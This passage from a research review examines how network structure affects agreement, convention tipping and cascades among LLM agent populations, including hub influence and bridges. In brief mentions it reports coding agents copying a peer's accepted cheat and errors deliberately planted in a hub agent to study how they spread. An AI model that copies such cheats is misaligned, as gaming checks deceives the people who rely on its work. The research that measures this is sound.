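On a random regular graph where each agent has four neighbours, agents agree more slowly than on the complete graph entirely because they meet the same partners again and again. A few neighbours can agree on one word while the agents next to them agree on the other, and each group keeps confirming its own choice. If the simulation reshuffled all the links before every interaction but kept each agent's number of neighbours the same, every agent would be equally likely to meet every other, as on the complete graph.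 The slowdown would then disappear, however few neighbours each agent had at any moment.

Passaro and colleagues ran this reshuffling test on the graph with hubs, using the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus. Reshuffling shortened the time to consensus in 31 of them and lengthened it in three. The typical reduction was 14%, but it was 45% for the ten slowest combinations.

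Hubs learn to coordinate only somewhat sooner than other agents. In the median case, agents with four or five neighbours needed about 1.5 times as many rounds as agents with 36 or more to reach the same success rate. But when each group reached that rate, the hubs had taken part in more than eight times as many interactions. An agent's success therefore depends mostly on how close the population is to agreement, and much less on the agent's own experience. This makes sense in a coordination game, where an agent can't succeed until its partners have settled too.

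Only Llama departs from the other models' order of graphs by speed of agreement, and it does so for eight word pairs. For two of these pairs, agents agree fastest on the complete graph, with no clear difference among the other three graphs. For three, the graph has no clear effect, and for the other three, the order is completely reversed. Adding neighbours to the random regular graph also had no consistent effect on Llama's speed, so whether more links speed up agreement depends on the model as well as the graph.

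### Predicting the speed from an eigenvalue

When agents exchange arguments instead of single words, connectivity still affects how fast they agree. The 20 agents that Yazici and colleagues studied converged at about the speed that DeGroot averaging predicts, and that speed depends on one property of the matrix of trust weights. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1, because averaging leaves a population that already agrees unchanged. The second-largest in absolute value, λ₂, gives the fraction of the most persistent disagreement that remains after each round. The time for disagreement to halve is therefore

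t½ = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

Suppose each of 20 agents puts 70% of the weight on its own opinion and divides the rest equally among its neighbours. On the complete graph, λ₂ is 0.7 − 0.3/19 ≈ 0.68, and disagreement halves in about 1.8 rounds. On a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, λ₂ is 0.7 + 0.3 cos(2π/20) ≈ 0.985, and disagreement halves in about 47 rounds. The ring is slower because agents on opposite sides can influence each other only through the agents between them.

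In 110 experiments, the measured halving times closely followed the formula. This match partly reflects how well Gemini 2.0 Flash follows an instruction to average, because the prompts specified what percentage of weight each agent should give its own opinion. When Yazici and colleagues left the percentages out, the final disagreement was about twice as large (a standard deviation of 0.165 instead of 0.083, on a scale from 0 to 1). Some of the variation in λ₂ also came from changing those percentages rather than the graph.

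### When the graph changes the winner

In the naming game, the graph rarely changes which word wins. Of the 42 combinations that always reached consensus, 40 favoured the same word on every graph, and the two exceptions both involved GPT-4o.

Network structure can change which word a population settles on. When the options were "she" and "he", populations of 1,000 agents on the complete graph settled on "she" in 95% of runs, and larger ones always did. On the random regular graph, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all runs with 100,000. When the options were "tall" and "short", "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs on the complete graph, while "short" won at least 94.5% on the random regular graph and 54–88% on the nearly even power-law graph. These reversals become more reliable as the population grows, so they can't be chance effects of small populations.

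By the same reshuffling argument, the reversal must depend on agents keeping the same partners, because a random regular graph with constantly reshuffled links is equivalent to the complete graph, where "she" and "tall" win. It is less clear why keeping the same partners favours the other word. Perhaps agents with mixed memories tend to prefer one word, which therefore wins when everyone meets everyone, while the other is harder to dislodge once a few neighbours share it. Being hard to dislodge could matter more on a sparse graph, where local groups form early and then compete along their borders. Passaro and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

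### When sparse graphs rescue agreement

For two of Llama's word pairs, "young"/"old" and "more"/"less", agents in large populations where everyone can meet everyone keep using both words indefinitely and never reach consensus. Sparse graphs favor consensus on these pairs more than the complete graph does, and the difference is already large in small populations.

| Word pair | Agents | Complete graph | Random regular graph, four neighbours |
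|---|---|---|---|
| young / old | 100 | 187 rounds | 38 rounds |
| young / old | 200 | 2,160 | 51 |
| young / old | 1,000 | no consensus | 64 |
| young / old | 100,000 | no consensus | 79 |
| more / less | 100 | 955 | 42 |
| more / less | 200 | 188,700 | 87 |
| more / less | 1,000 | no consensus | 508, in the 10% of runs that agreed |
| more / less | 100,000 | no consensus | no consensus |

The times for 100 and 200 agents are means, and the others are medians. The nearly even power-law graph also lets agents reach agreement on "young" and "old" at every size from 1,000 agents up, though more slowly, in 108 to 267 rounds. The graph with hubs does so in only 7% of runs with 1,000 agents and never in larger populations. Either its hubs or its higher density could be responsible. In the tests with 200 agents, the random regular graph had lost much of its advantage by the time each agent had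 about a dozen neighbours.

When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every interaction, neither pair reached consensus in any run on the two sparsest graphs, at any size. Another Llama pair, used as a control, still reached consensus every time, so reshuffling doesn't prevent agreement in general, but the first two pairs need persistent partners to reach consensus on these graphs.

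A likely reason is that an agent on a large complete graph draws its partners from the whole population, so it keeps hearing both words, and its memory and choices stay mixed. Only a chance imbalance can move the population towards one word, and such imbalances become relatively smaller as the population grows. An agent with four fixed partners is in a much smaller group, which can easily come to favour one word by chance and then reinforce it. This local reinforcement delays agreement for most word pairs, but it gets agreement started for this one.

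People showed nearly the opposite pattern in an experiment that Passaro and colleagues cite. The players formed a shared convention when they could meet everyone, but not on one-dimensional lattices or on random networks where each had four neighbours.

### Clusters that settle on different conventions

Random regular graphs have almost no clusters, so they can't show what happens when an agent's neighbours are mostly connected to one another. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested this in the naming game with 16 live agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash and choosing among ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. In all eight graphs, every agent had three neighbours. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions, and each combination of graph and memory length had 18 runs, for 432 in total.

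Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call four of the graphs decentralised and four centralised. Every agent has the same number of neighbours, so no graph has a hub. The "centralised" graphs score higher on the clustering measure (0.37–0.50, against 0–0.25 for the others) and generally have longer paths, so "clustered" describes them better.

| Memory | Rounds to settle, decentralised | Rounds to settle, clustered | Final matches, decentralised | Final matches, clustered |
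|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 interactions | 419 | 926 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 interactions | 482 | 284 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 interactions | 615 | 190 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

A round here is a single interaction between two agents, so 16 of them make up one of Passaro and colleagues' population rounds. Agents have settled once the number of letters in use falls to roughly its final level and stays there. With a memory of 10, agents on clustered graphs settled about three times as fast as those on decentralised graphs, but they settled on several conventions. More letters stayed in use on clustered graphs than on decentralised ones at every memory length, and longer memory increased the number on both.

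Memory has this double effect because of how the agents choose. Their choices are better explained by agents expecting partners to repeat their recent choices than by agents repeating whatever recently earned points. Suppose an agent picks the letter it remembers its partners choosing most often, and its partners all switch to a new letter. With a memory of 2, the agent follows after two interactions, and with a memory of 10, after six. Each round involves 2 of the 16 agents, so an agent interacts about once every 8 rounds, and switching takes about 16 rounds with the shorter memory and 48 with the longer.

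On a decentralised graph, such delays add up because most agents have to switch before one letter can win. In a cluster, an agent's long memory fills with the same letter from the same few partners, so an occasional different letter from outside doesn't change the agent's choice. Agents with a memory of 2 do respond to outside letters, which is probably why clustered graphs take so long to settle when memory is short.

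The number of letters in use is an imperfect measure of how many camps have formed. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted the letters that appeared in the last 50 interactions. On decentralised graphs with a memory of 10, about 15% of those interactions still failed. Every failure involves two different letters, so part of the count reflects unfinished disagreement. The choices don't seem specific to one model. Given the same 240 histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Gemini's choice in 95.4% and GPT-4o-mini matched it in 94.2%, though neither Haiku nor GPT-4o-mini played a full game.

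### A ring on which everyone agrees with their neighbours

Agents can also disagree across a population without forming separate groups. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) asked panels of 50 agents to estimate the time of day at which an event peaked. On the main ring, each agent saw the estimates of the five or seven agents on each side. Around the ring, the starting estimates went once through the 24 hours in order, so neighbours began close together and opposite sides began about 12 hours apart. The researchers prompted agents to give equal weight to their own estimate and their neighbours'.

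With gpt-5-mini set to low or medium reasoning effort, all 20 panels on the ring kept an arrangement in which every agent nearly agreed with its neighbours while the panel as a whole covered the full 24 hours. This arrangement is stable under averaging because an agent at 3 o'clock has equally many neighbours slightly earlier and slightly later, so their average is also 3 o'clock. When Hirota and colleagues rewired the ring at random, keeping each agent's number of neighbours the same, all 25 rewired panels in their main comparison agreed on a common time.

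This is unusually clean evidence that the arrangement of links can determine whether agents agree, since the rewiring didn't change the density or create hubs. But it relies on a question whose answers form a circle. On an ordinary scale, the agents with the lowest estimates have only equal or higher neighbours, so averaging raises their estimates, and on a connected graph all the estimates eventually converge. The orderly start matters less than one might expect. When Hirota and colleagues shuffled the starting times, both medium-effort panels on the ring still ended with times winding around the clock, though two panels are very few.

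More reasoning effort didn't help the agents in the ring agree. At minimal effort, gpt-5-mini followed the averaging instruction loosely and the outcomes varied. At higher effort, it followed the instruction closely, so the disagreement persisted more reliably.

### When one answer is easier to give up

Agents have little preference among letters or clock times, but they do favour particular answers to many other questions. In their 2025 peer-pressure study, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert put 100 Gemini 1.5 Flash agents on ten graphs and asked whether their feeling toward green energy was positive because of its financial benefits. Each agent had 19 neighbours on every graph except the complete one. A random 20% of the agents started with the minority answer.

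When the minority said "Yes", every run on every graph reached consensus, in about four to five population rounds. When the minority said "No", the outcome depended on the graph. A lattice that links each agent to those nearby always reached consensus, in 4.8 rounds on average. The complete graph and two others, including the most tightly clustered one, never did. Two graphs built to have high betweenness reached consensus in 40% and 50% of runs, and took more than 14 rounds when they did.

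How individual agents respond to disagreement explains much of this. In separate tests of the same question, an agent that had answered "Yes" became more likely than not to switch once about 55% of its peers disagreed, while an agent that had answered "No" needed about 95%. Agents in a 20% minority see roughly 80% disagreement on any graph. That is far above the "Yes" threshold, so a "Yes" minority switches on every graph, but it is below the "No" threshold. On the complete graph, all members of a "No" minority see nearly the same 80%, so none of them switch.

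With only 19 neighbours, some agents see a more one-sided sample. If the "No" agents are placed at random, about 7% of them have at most one other "No" agent among their neighbours, which puts them near the threshold. When one of them switches, any remaining "No" neighbour it has is left with one fewer "No" neighbour of its own. This effect is weak in the most clustered graph, because agents in a tight cluster all see nearly the same neighbours, much like agents on a small complete graph. But clustering alone doesn't determine how often agents agree, because the lattice and the graph that agreed in 40% of runs have the same clustering, 0.73.

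These thresholds come from agents with 10 peers, and Baumann and Starnini's results for mistral:7b suggest they might differ for agents with 19 or 99. Each condition had only ten runs, so the ranking of the slower graphs is uncertain.

### Where opinions end up depends mainly on the model

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small open models change their confidence in a claim after hearing one peer's estimate. When two agents heard each other's estimates, their average confidence drifted, though it would have stayed the same if they had simply averaged. Llama-3.1-8B drifted up by 0.19 on true claims and down by 0.09 on false ones, while Qwen2.5-1.5B drifted up by about 0.10 on both. In all eight models, some updates also moved away from the peer's estimate, which averaging can't produce.

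Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 live agents for eight rounds on complete, ring, star and small-world graphs. Changing the graph moved a model's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured responses, connectivity explained practically none of the variation in the final average. Changing only the wording of peers' messages moved that average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model.

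The title overstates the evidence, because the main comparison is of where the average opinion ends up, not how fast agents agree. In the large simulations, each agent also heard from only one neighbour per round and responded the same way regardless of how many it had, so the degree effects that Baumann and Starnini found could not appear. Still, the result fits the pull toward a shared opinion that Probine and colleagues measured. It needn't conflict with GPT-4o's reversals either, because the graph can probably change the outcome when a model has only a slight preference between two words, but not when every exchange pushes opinions in the same direction.

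Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) compared random and small-world graphs in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models*, and also found that the choice of models matters more than the graph. They had 48 agents judge medical statements, such as whether a drug treats asthma, after reading a summary of their neighbours' judgements. They varied the graph, the agents' assigned professions and the models over 2,560 runs of ten rounds each.

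Savcisens and colleagues found that when the population mixed a general-purpose model with specialist versions, the share of agents holding the most common answer rose by 0.19 on random graphs and 0.17 on small-world ones. When all agents ran the general-purpose model, the share barely changed on either graph, but it had little room to change because most runs began in full agreement. They also reproduced the level of consensus slightly better from the population's overall mix of answers than from those of each agent's neighbours. This suggests the graphs did little to keep different parts of the population apart, so the result may not extend to graphs with strongly separated groups.

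### Model bias that looks like a network effect

A model's bias can be mistaken for an effect of the graph when the graph controls how often that bias can influence opinions. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They varied the graph's homophily, the tendency of links to join agents with similar opinions. Low homophily helped opinions converge, and high homophily could preserve separate camps, much as theories of human opinion predict. But under comparable network conditions, opinions developed differently in the two models they tested.

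Opinions run from 0 to 6. An agent that accepts its opponent's argument moves one step toward the opponent's opinion, and one that rejects the argument moves one step away. If the two already hold the same opinion, neither changes it.

Suppose a model accepts 60% of arguments from agents more favourable to the statement than itself and 40% of arguments from less favourable ones, and ignores the rest. If agents from opposite camps debate and are equally likely to be the listener, the listener's opinion rises by (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.1 steps on average. Ten debates per agent then raise the average opinion by about half a step if half of all debates cross between the camps, but by only about a tenth of a step if a tenth of them do.

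The graph determines only how many debates take place between the camps, while the model's bias determines which way those debates move opinion. With this model, the well-mixed population would move toward the statement and the divided one would hardly move. A model with the opposite bias would move the well-mixed population away from the statement by the same amount. An experimenter who compared the two graphs using only this model might wrongly conclude that contact between camps makes agents more favourable.

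## What well-connected agents can start or overturn

A hub reaches more agents than its neighbours do, so its beliefs should have more influence on the population's final beliefs. Under DeGroot averaging, a short derivation shows exactly how much more.

### A hub's weight in an average

Suppose that all links run both ways and that each agent's next opinion is the plain average of its neighbours' opinions. Multiply every agent's new opinion by its degree and add up the results. For an agent with k neighbours, k times the new opinion is just the sum of those neighbours' old opinions. Over the whole population, each old opinion therefore appears once for every neighbour its holder has, so the total is the same as before:

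Σᵢ kᵢ xᵢ(t + 1) = Σᵢ kᵢ xᵢ(t)

If the agents eventually agree on one opinion, that opinion times the sum of all degrees must equal the starting total. Agent i's starting opinion therefore has a weight in the final one of

πᵢ = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ

In a star of ten agents, the centre has degree 9 and the others have degree 1, so the degrees add up to 18. The centre's weight is 9/18, or one half, and each outer agent's is 1/18. In a complete graph of ten agents, each agent's weight is 1/10.

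Plain averaging never settles in the star. If the centre starts at 1 and the others at 0, they swap opinions every round. The swapping dies out if every agent puts the same fraction of weight on its own opinion, which leaves the weights πᵢ unchanged. If that fraction is half, all ten agents reach 0.5 after one round. If each agent instead counts itself as one more neighbour, the centre's weight πᵢ falls to 10/28, or 36%.

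Each edge adds 1 to the degree of both agents it connects, so πᵢ is also agent i's share of all edge ends. In a large network, even a big hub has a small share. The oldest agent in a 1,000-agent scale-free graph with mean degree 4 has about 63 of the 4,000 edge ends, a weight of 1.6%.

Probine and colleagues found that language-model agents also drift towards an opinion that their model favours. The hub's starting opinion therefore soon stops mattering, but a hub that never changes its opinion can still have a lasting effect. Suppose that the agents in the star of ten take 70% of their next opinion from their neighbours' average and 30% from a shared opinion of 0. If the centre always holds 1, the outer agents settle at 0.7. If one outer agent always holds 1, the other nine agents settle at about 0.1 on average.

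### The same error at the centre and at the edge

Xie and colleagues used two star-shaped frameworks, each with four agents, and planted an error in either the central agent or one of the workers.

| Framework | Adoption when the error starts at the hub | When it starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

The number of links accounts for only part of this gap. In a four-agent star, the centre has three times as many links as an outer agent, and therefore three times the DeGroot weight. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to eigenvector centrality, but the centre's eigenvector centrality is only √3 ≈ 1.7 times that of an outer agent.

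The rest probably comes from the hub's control over what workers read. Workers don't read one another's messages directly, so a worker's error can reach the others only if the hub repeats it, and the hub can stop the error by leaving it out of the next instruction. When the hub held the error, the whole team adopted it. Average adoption was low enough that the hub can't have taken up a worker's error in more than about 16% of the CrewAI runs or 10% of the LangGraph runs.

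Some of the containment may have happened even earlier. One adopter is 25% of a team of four, so in many runs the worker with the planted error can't have adopted it either. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the supervisor selects it, so perhaps some of these workers never got a turn.

The central agent in the experiment also has authority over the workers. They follow its instructions, whereas it evaluates what they send back. A central agent that couldn't give orders might spread its errors less reliably. However, *Patterns of Nonlinear Opinion Formation on Networks* (2020) describes a theoretical model in which position alone can be enough. An input to the most central agent sets off a cascade, while the same input to an outer agent leaves the group neutral.

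### Overturning an established convention

Overturning an established convention is a harder test of a hub's influence than starting one, because agents already agree on something else. Passaro and colleagues filled the memories of 10,000 agents in the naming game with agreement on one word. They then made some agents a committed minority that always says the other word. The critical mass is the smallest committed share that flips the population to that word in at least half of 200 runs.

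| Position of the committed agents | Critical mass, graph with pronounced hubs | Critical mass, nearly even graph |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the graph with hubs, 260 committed agents in the best positions have the same effect as 1,600 in random positions or about 3,500 in the worst positions. For every model and word pair, placing committed agents at hubs took no more of them than placing them at random, which in turn took no more than placing them at the least-connected positions.

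Each figure in the table is a median of 88 values, which come from four models, eleven word pairs and both directions of change. The values vary widely. For hubs on the graph with pronounced hubs, the mean is 9.0%, more than three times the median, because some conventions are almost impossible to overturn. Three of QwQ-32B's conventions were overturned only when nearly 98% of the population was committed, even though committed agents filled the best-connected positions first. In two word pairs, Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned the starting word even when none of them were committed.

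*Social Structure and Opinion Formation*, a theoretical paper about people, predicts this kind of fragility. In its model, a few well-connected people can have a larger effect than others, so an opinion that a large group seems to hold can almost disappear in a short time.

### Counting interactions instead of agents

The three critical masses on the graph with hubs are very different as shares of agents but almost equal as shares of edge ends. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have a mean degree of 54.8, compared with 8.64 for the whole graph, so they hold 0.025 × 54.8 / 8.64 ≈ 16% of edge ends. A random 16% of agents holds about the same share.

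Agents with four or five neighbours have a mean degree of 4.36, compared with 8.64 for the whole network. If the least-connected 35% had a mean degree of 4.36, they would hold 0.35 × 4.36 / 8.64 ≈ 18% of edge ends. Their actual share is closer to 16.5%, because the experiment fills positions in order of degree, using nearly all the agents with four neighbours before any with five.

The nearly even graph gives the same pattern. The power law that generates its degrees implies that the best-connected 6.4% of agents hold about 12.5% of edge ends, a random 12.8% hold about 12.8%, and the least-connected 15.4% hold about 12.9%.

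A committed minority's share of edge ends could matter more than its share of agents. If each interaction picks a random edge, the chance that an ordinary agent's next partner belongs to the minority is close to the minority's share of edge ends. An ordinary agent would therefore hear the new word about as often from 260 hubs as from 3,500 poorly connected agents.

This calculation uses medians pooled over models, word pairs and directions, so it may not hold for each model, pair or direction separately. Passaro and colleagues give separate figures for QwQ on the pair "wife"/"husband". In the easier direction, the critical mass on the graph with hubs was 7.0% when the best-connected agents were chosen, 21.8% when agents were chosen at random and 39.0% when the least-connected were chosen. These groups held about 29%, 22% and 19% of edge ends. Choosing hubs still required by far the fewest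 agents, but a larger share of the interactions.

If hubs are powerful because they interact more often, limiting their interactions should make them less powerful. Suppose each interaction starts with a random agent, which then picks one of its neighbours at random. An agent of degree k then has about 1 + k/⟨k⟩ interactions per round instead of 2k/⟨k⟩. The best-connected 2.5% would take up about 9% of the places in interactions instead of 16%, so overturning a convention by starting from the hubs would probably take more agents. Passaro and colleagues compared how fast agents reach agreement under these two rules, but did not compare the critical mass.

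### Do networks tip more easily than complete graphs?

On a complete graph, all agents have the same degree, so no position is best for a committed minority. A fair comparison with a network therefore places the network's committed agents at random. In the table, the preferred word is the one a model's agents usually settle on when any agent can meet any other.

| Model | Word to overturn | Random regular graph | Graph with hubs | Complete graph |
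|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | preferred | 12.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | other | 5.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | preferred | 12.8% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | other | 10.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | preferred | 42.2% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | other | 7.0% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | preferred | 30.7% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | other | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents abandon an established word more easily on networks than when all agents can meet, whether or not it is the preferred one. QwQ agents also do so when the established word is the less preferred one. In these cases, a test in which all agents can meet would overstate how stable a convention is on a network.

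Llama is the clearest exception to the usual order, because overturning its preferred word takes a larger minority on the random regular graph than on the complete graph. A handful of agents can often overturn its less preferred word, and the graph makes no significant difference. The minority needed to overturn QwQ's preferred word differs between graphs, but not in any consistent order.

In the five cases that follow the usual order, the graph with hubs is harder to tip than the random regular graph. Hubs therefore make these populations fragile when someone can choose the committed agents' positions, but not when the positions are random. The graph with hubs has about twice as many links as the random regular graph, and the complete graph is even harder to tip, so density could explain why random placement works less well on the graph with hubs.

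### One hub as the seed of a cascade

A single well-connected agent that shares something once may achieve much less than a committed minority, whose many agents keep repeating the same word. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) tested the popular idea that a small group of influential people drives changes in public opinion. They simulated cascades among 10,000 people with fractional thresholds and called the 10% who directly influence the most others "influentials". They compared cascades started by one influential with those started by an average person.

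When the average person influenced three others, an influential directly influenced about six but started cascades barely larger than the average person's. In networks that allowed large cascades, almost anyone could start one. The influentials' advantage in cascade size exceeded their advantage in direct influence only near the upper edge of the range in which cascades were possible.

Watts and Dodds also tried networks with much more unequal influence, where one person influenced 119 others and the average was three. At the lower edge of the cascade range, influentials started cascades more than ten times as large as average, though they directly influenced only about six times as many people. But cascades in these networks were generally smaller, because the early adopters who had to spread them further had fewer people to influence. Under simple contagion, the influentials' advantage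 was always less than proportional to their direct influence.

Watts and Dodds doubted that such extreme influence was common among people, since they knew of no study in which one person had directly influenced more than 100 others. Such influence is easy to create in agent systems, where a lead agent can have hundreds of helpers that all read its instructions. The exceptions to Watts and Dodds's conclusion may therefore be more common among agents than among people.

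The responses that Baumann and Starnini measured for mistral:7b show when the choice of seed matters. The following calculation compares an ordinary seed with a hub that has 100 contacts. It assumes that every ordinary agent has three contacts and that the graph is very large with few short loops. It counts only agents that share after seeing one sharer.

| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Further sharers from an ordinary seed | Further sharers from the hub |
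|---|---|---|---|
| In favour of a right to own guns | 0.82 | large cascade in 99% of runs | large cascade in practically every run |
| In favour of defunding the police | 0.23 | 1.3 | 43 |
| In favour of limiting migration | 0.20 | 1.0 | 33 |
| In favour of stopping migration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2 |

Watts and Dodds's conclusion holds almost perfectly for the gun post, because an ordinary seed nearly always succeeds, so starting with the hub helps little. For the other posts, the hub reaches about 33 times as many agents as the ordinary seed, in proportion to its number of contacts, but the cascade soon dies out.

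A cascade of 43 sharers is small in a population of thousands, but one that size could cover an entire team of 40 agents. This may be why hubs look so powerful in the teams Xie and colleagues studied, where the centre reaches every worker in one step.

How readily a hub's neighbours adopt also matters. *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (2011) tested this on 42 simulated networks, some random, some small-world and some scale-free, and found that the number of easily persuaded agents next to the seeds helped predict cascade size in every network. A hub whose readers check its claims may therefore be a worse seed than a less connected agent whose readers don't.

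### Persuading a hub

A hub can spread a post that starts elsewhere only after it has been persuaded to share it. A mistral:7b agent with 152 contacts must see about 12 to 18 of them share a post before it is more likely than not to share it too. Early in a cascade that starts from a single ordinary agent, a hub usually sees one or two sharers and doesn't share the post. The post must therefore spread first through agents with few contacts, which fits Watts and Dodds's view that easily influenced people drive most cascades by influencing one another.

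Later in the cascade, the hub becomes easier to persuade than the agents around it because it needs a smaller fraction of its contacts to have shared. If sharers are spread evenly through the population, the hub usually joins first.

The opinion model in *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) predicts that central nodes rarely change their views, even when a large majority disagrees with them. By contrast, a Mistral:7b hub shares in response to a small minority of its contacts. A hub in a coding team might be swayed even more easily. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat was enough to make most of the gpt-4.1 agents copy it, so a lead agent that reads everyone's code could be among the first to adopt one.

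A hub's resistance to other agents' claims doesn't help when the error is already in its own instructions or when someone replaces it with a committed agent. Xie and colleagues' hub injections and Passaro and colleagues' committed hubs both start this way, so the results show what a hub can do once it holds a claim, but not how often other agents would persuade it to adopt one.

### Core position and the choice of several seeds

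A hub can also have many neighbours and still be poorly placed, because those neighbours may have few other links. Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, measured position by peeling a network in layers. They removed every node with one link, then kept removing any node left with one link or none until no such nodes remained. The removed nodes form the outermost layer, or shell. Repeating the process with two links, then three, and so on eventually leaves the core.

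Kitsak and colleagues simulated simple contagion on four real networks: LiveJournal friendships, email contacts in a university department, contacts between hospital patients, and actors who had appeared in the same adult films. Seeds in the core produced the largest outbreaks, mostly regardless of their degree. Many hubs were in the outer shells and started only small outbreaks. Betweenness predicted outbreak size worse than degree or shell did.

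This objection to hubs doesn't apply to Passaro and colleagues' graphs, because they have the same kind of random wiring that Kitsak and colleagues tested. When Kitsak and colleagues randomly rewired a real network while keeping every node's degree, all the hubs ended up in the core. Where a claim starts also matters little when agents pass it on readily, because it then reaches most of the network from almost anywhere. Core position should matter most for claims that agents are reluctant to pass on, in networks with a strong core and thinly connected outskirts.

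Ranking agents by shell can also fail to identify the best seed. In a star, removing the outer agents leaves the centre with no links, so all the agents belong to the same shell, even though the centre is the best seed. As its title indicates, *Core-like groups result in invalidation of identifying super-spreader by k-shell decomposition* (2014) reports another failure, caused by groups that resemble a core.

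Core nodes were the best single seeds in the hospital network, but when an outbreak started from several nodes at once, those with the highest degree spread it further than those in the innermost shells. Core nodes tend to be close together, so their outbreaks overlap. Kitsak and colleagues got the widest spread by choosing highly ranked seeds with no direct links between them.

A more general method is to add seeds one at a time, always choosing the agent expected to add the most adopters. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos proved in 2003 that when each exposure has an independent chance of success, this greedy method reaches on average at least about 63% as many agents as the best possible set of seeds. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a new seed adds less when there are already more seeds.

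That assumption can fail under complex contagion. On the ring lattice where each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side and needs two adopting neighbours, one seed converts nobody, but two adjacent seeds lead everyone to adopt. Mistral:7b behaves somewhat like this with the call to stop migration when it has only two or three contacts, but not with the gun post. The best seeds for the gun post are therefore probably far apart, while the call to stop migration may need seeds that share neighbours.

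## Bridges, gatekeepers and the blocking of a cascade

A bridge is influential because the groups it connects have few other links to each other, not because many agents read it, as with a hub. An agent at a bridge can therefore pass on a claim, weaken it or stop it. How well claims spread across the bridge depends on how many neighbours an agent needs to hear from before it adopts a claim.

### What a single link can carry

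Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, explained why the links between separate groups of people are usually weak ties, such as those between acquaintances. If Ann is close to both Ben and Carla, then Ben and Carla probably get to know each other too. News can then travel from Ann to Ben through Carla as well as directly. A strong tie is therefore almost never a bridge, meaning the only route between two people. A rumour told only to close friends keeps returning to people who have already heard it, so rumours reach new groups mainly through acquaintances.

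Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, focused on the people who link groups rather than on the links themselves. A structural hole is a gap between groups, and a broker is someone with contacts on both sides. Opinions and behaviour vary less within groups than between them, so brokers are familiar with more ways of thinking than other people.

Granovetter thought weak ties help spread "whatever is to be diffused". Centola and Macy accept this for news and job openings, but not for behaviour that is costly, risky or controversial. People often want to hear a surprising story from several sources before they believe it, and a new technology may be worth having only once others have it. A weak tie supplies only one source, so such behaviour needs a bridge of several parallel links to spread between groups.

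An example with two groups of ten agents, A and B, shows the difference. Every agent is linked to the nine others in its group, and every agent in A already holds the same claim.

| Links between the groups | Final adopters if one adopting neighbour is enough | Final adopters if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 10 |
| Three, joining three separate pairs | 20 | 10 |
| Three, two of which end at the same agent in B | 20 | 20 |

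If one adopting neighbour is enough, the agent in B at the end of a single link adopts the claim, and the rest of B follows in the next round. If agents need two, that agent sees only one adopter and the claim stays in A. Three links between separate pairs don't help, because each of the three linked agents in B still sees only one adopter. In the last row, the agent with two links to A adopts first. The agent at the end of the third link then has one adopting neighbour in each group, so it adopts too, and the other eight follow. Three links placed at random form this pattern only about a quarter of the time.

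A bridge can work in only one direction even though all its links run both ways. If the three links in the last row start at three different agents in A, a claim that begins in B can't cross into A, because each of those three agents sees only one adopter.

As on the ring, these barriers block the claim completely only if thresholds are strict. If an agent with one adopting neighbour has a 5% chance of adopting in each round, the claim crosses even a single link and reaches every agent in B after about 24 rounds on average.

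The language models measured so far differ in whether a single link between groups could spread a behavior. Mistral:7b almost never shared a political post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, so in groups where each agent has 10 contacts, neither one link nor three would reliably spread such a post. But one accepted cheat was enough to get most gpt-5.6-luna agents to cheat, so a single link between two coding teams could spread cheating from one to the other.

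*Complex contagions* (2022) reports that wide bridges between groups of people typically consist of strong ties, because strong ties cluster together. In a population of agents, the operator can choose how wide a bridge is. One shared contact between two teams will pass on facts that agents accept at first hearing, but a new working practice may spread only if two or three members of one team read the other team's output.

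### The brokerage penalty

Burt's brokers benefit from seeing different ways of doing things, but the same position is a handicap in a game that rewards agents for matching their partners. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found this handicap in their naming game, where 16 agents each had three neighbours and tried to pick the same letter as each partner. They compared each agent with the average for its own graph, so differences between graphs can't explain the result.

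| Memory | Slope of success rate on betweenness | Slope of success rate on clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 interactions | −0.49 | +0.24 |
| 5 interactions | −0.69 | +0.35 |
| 10 interactions | −0.67 | +0.39 |

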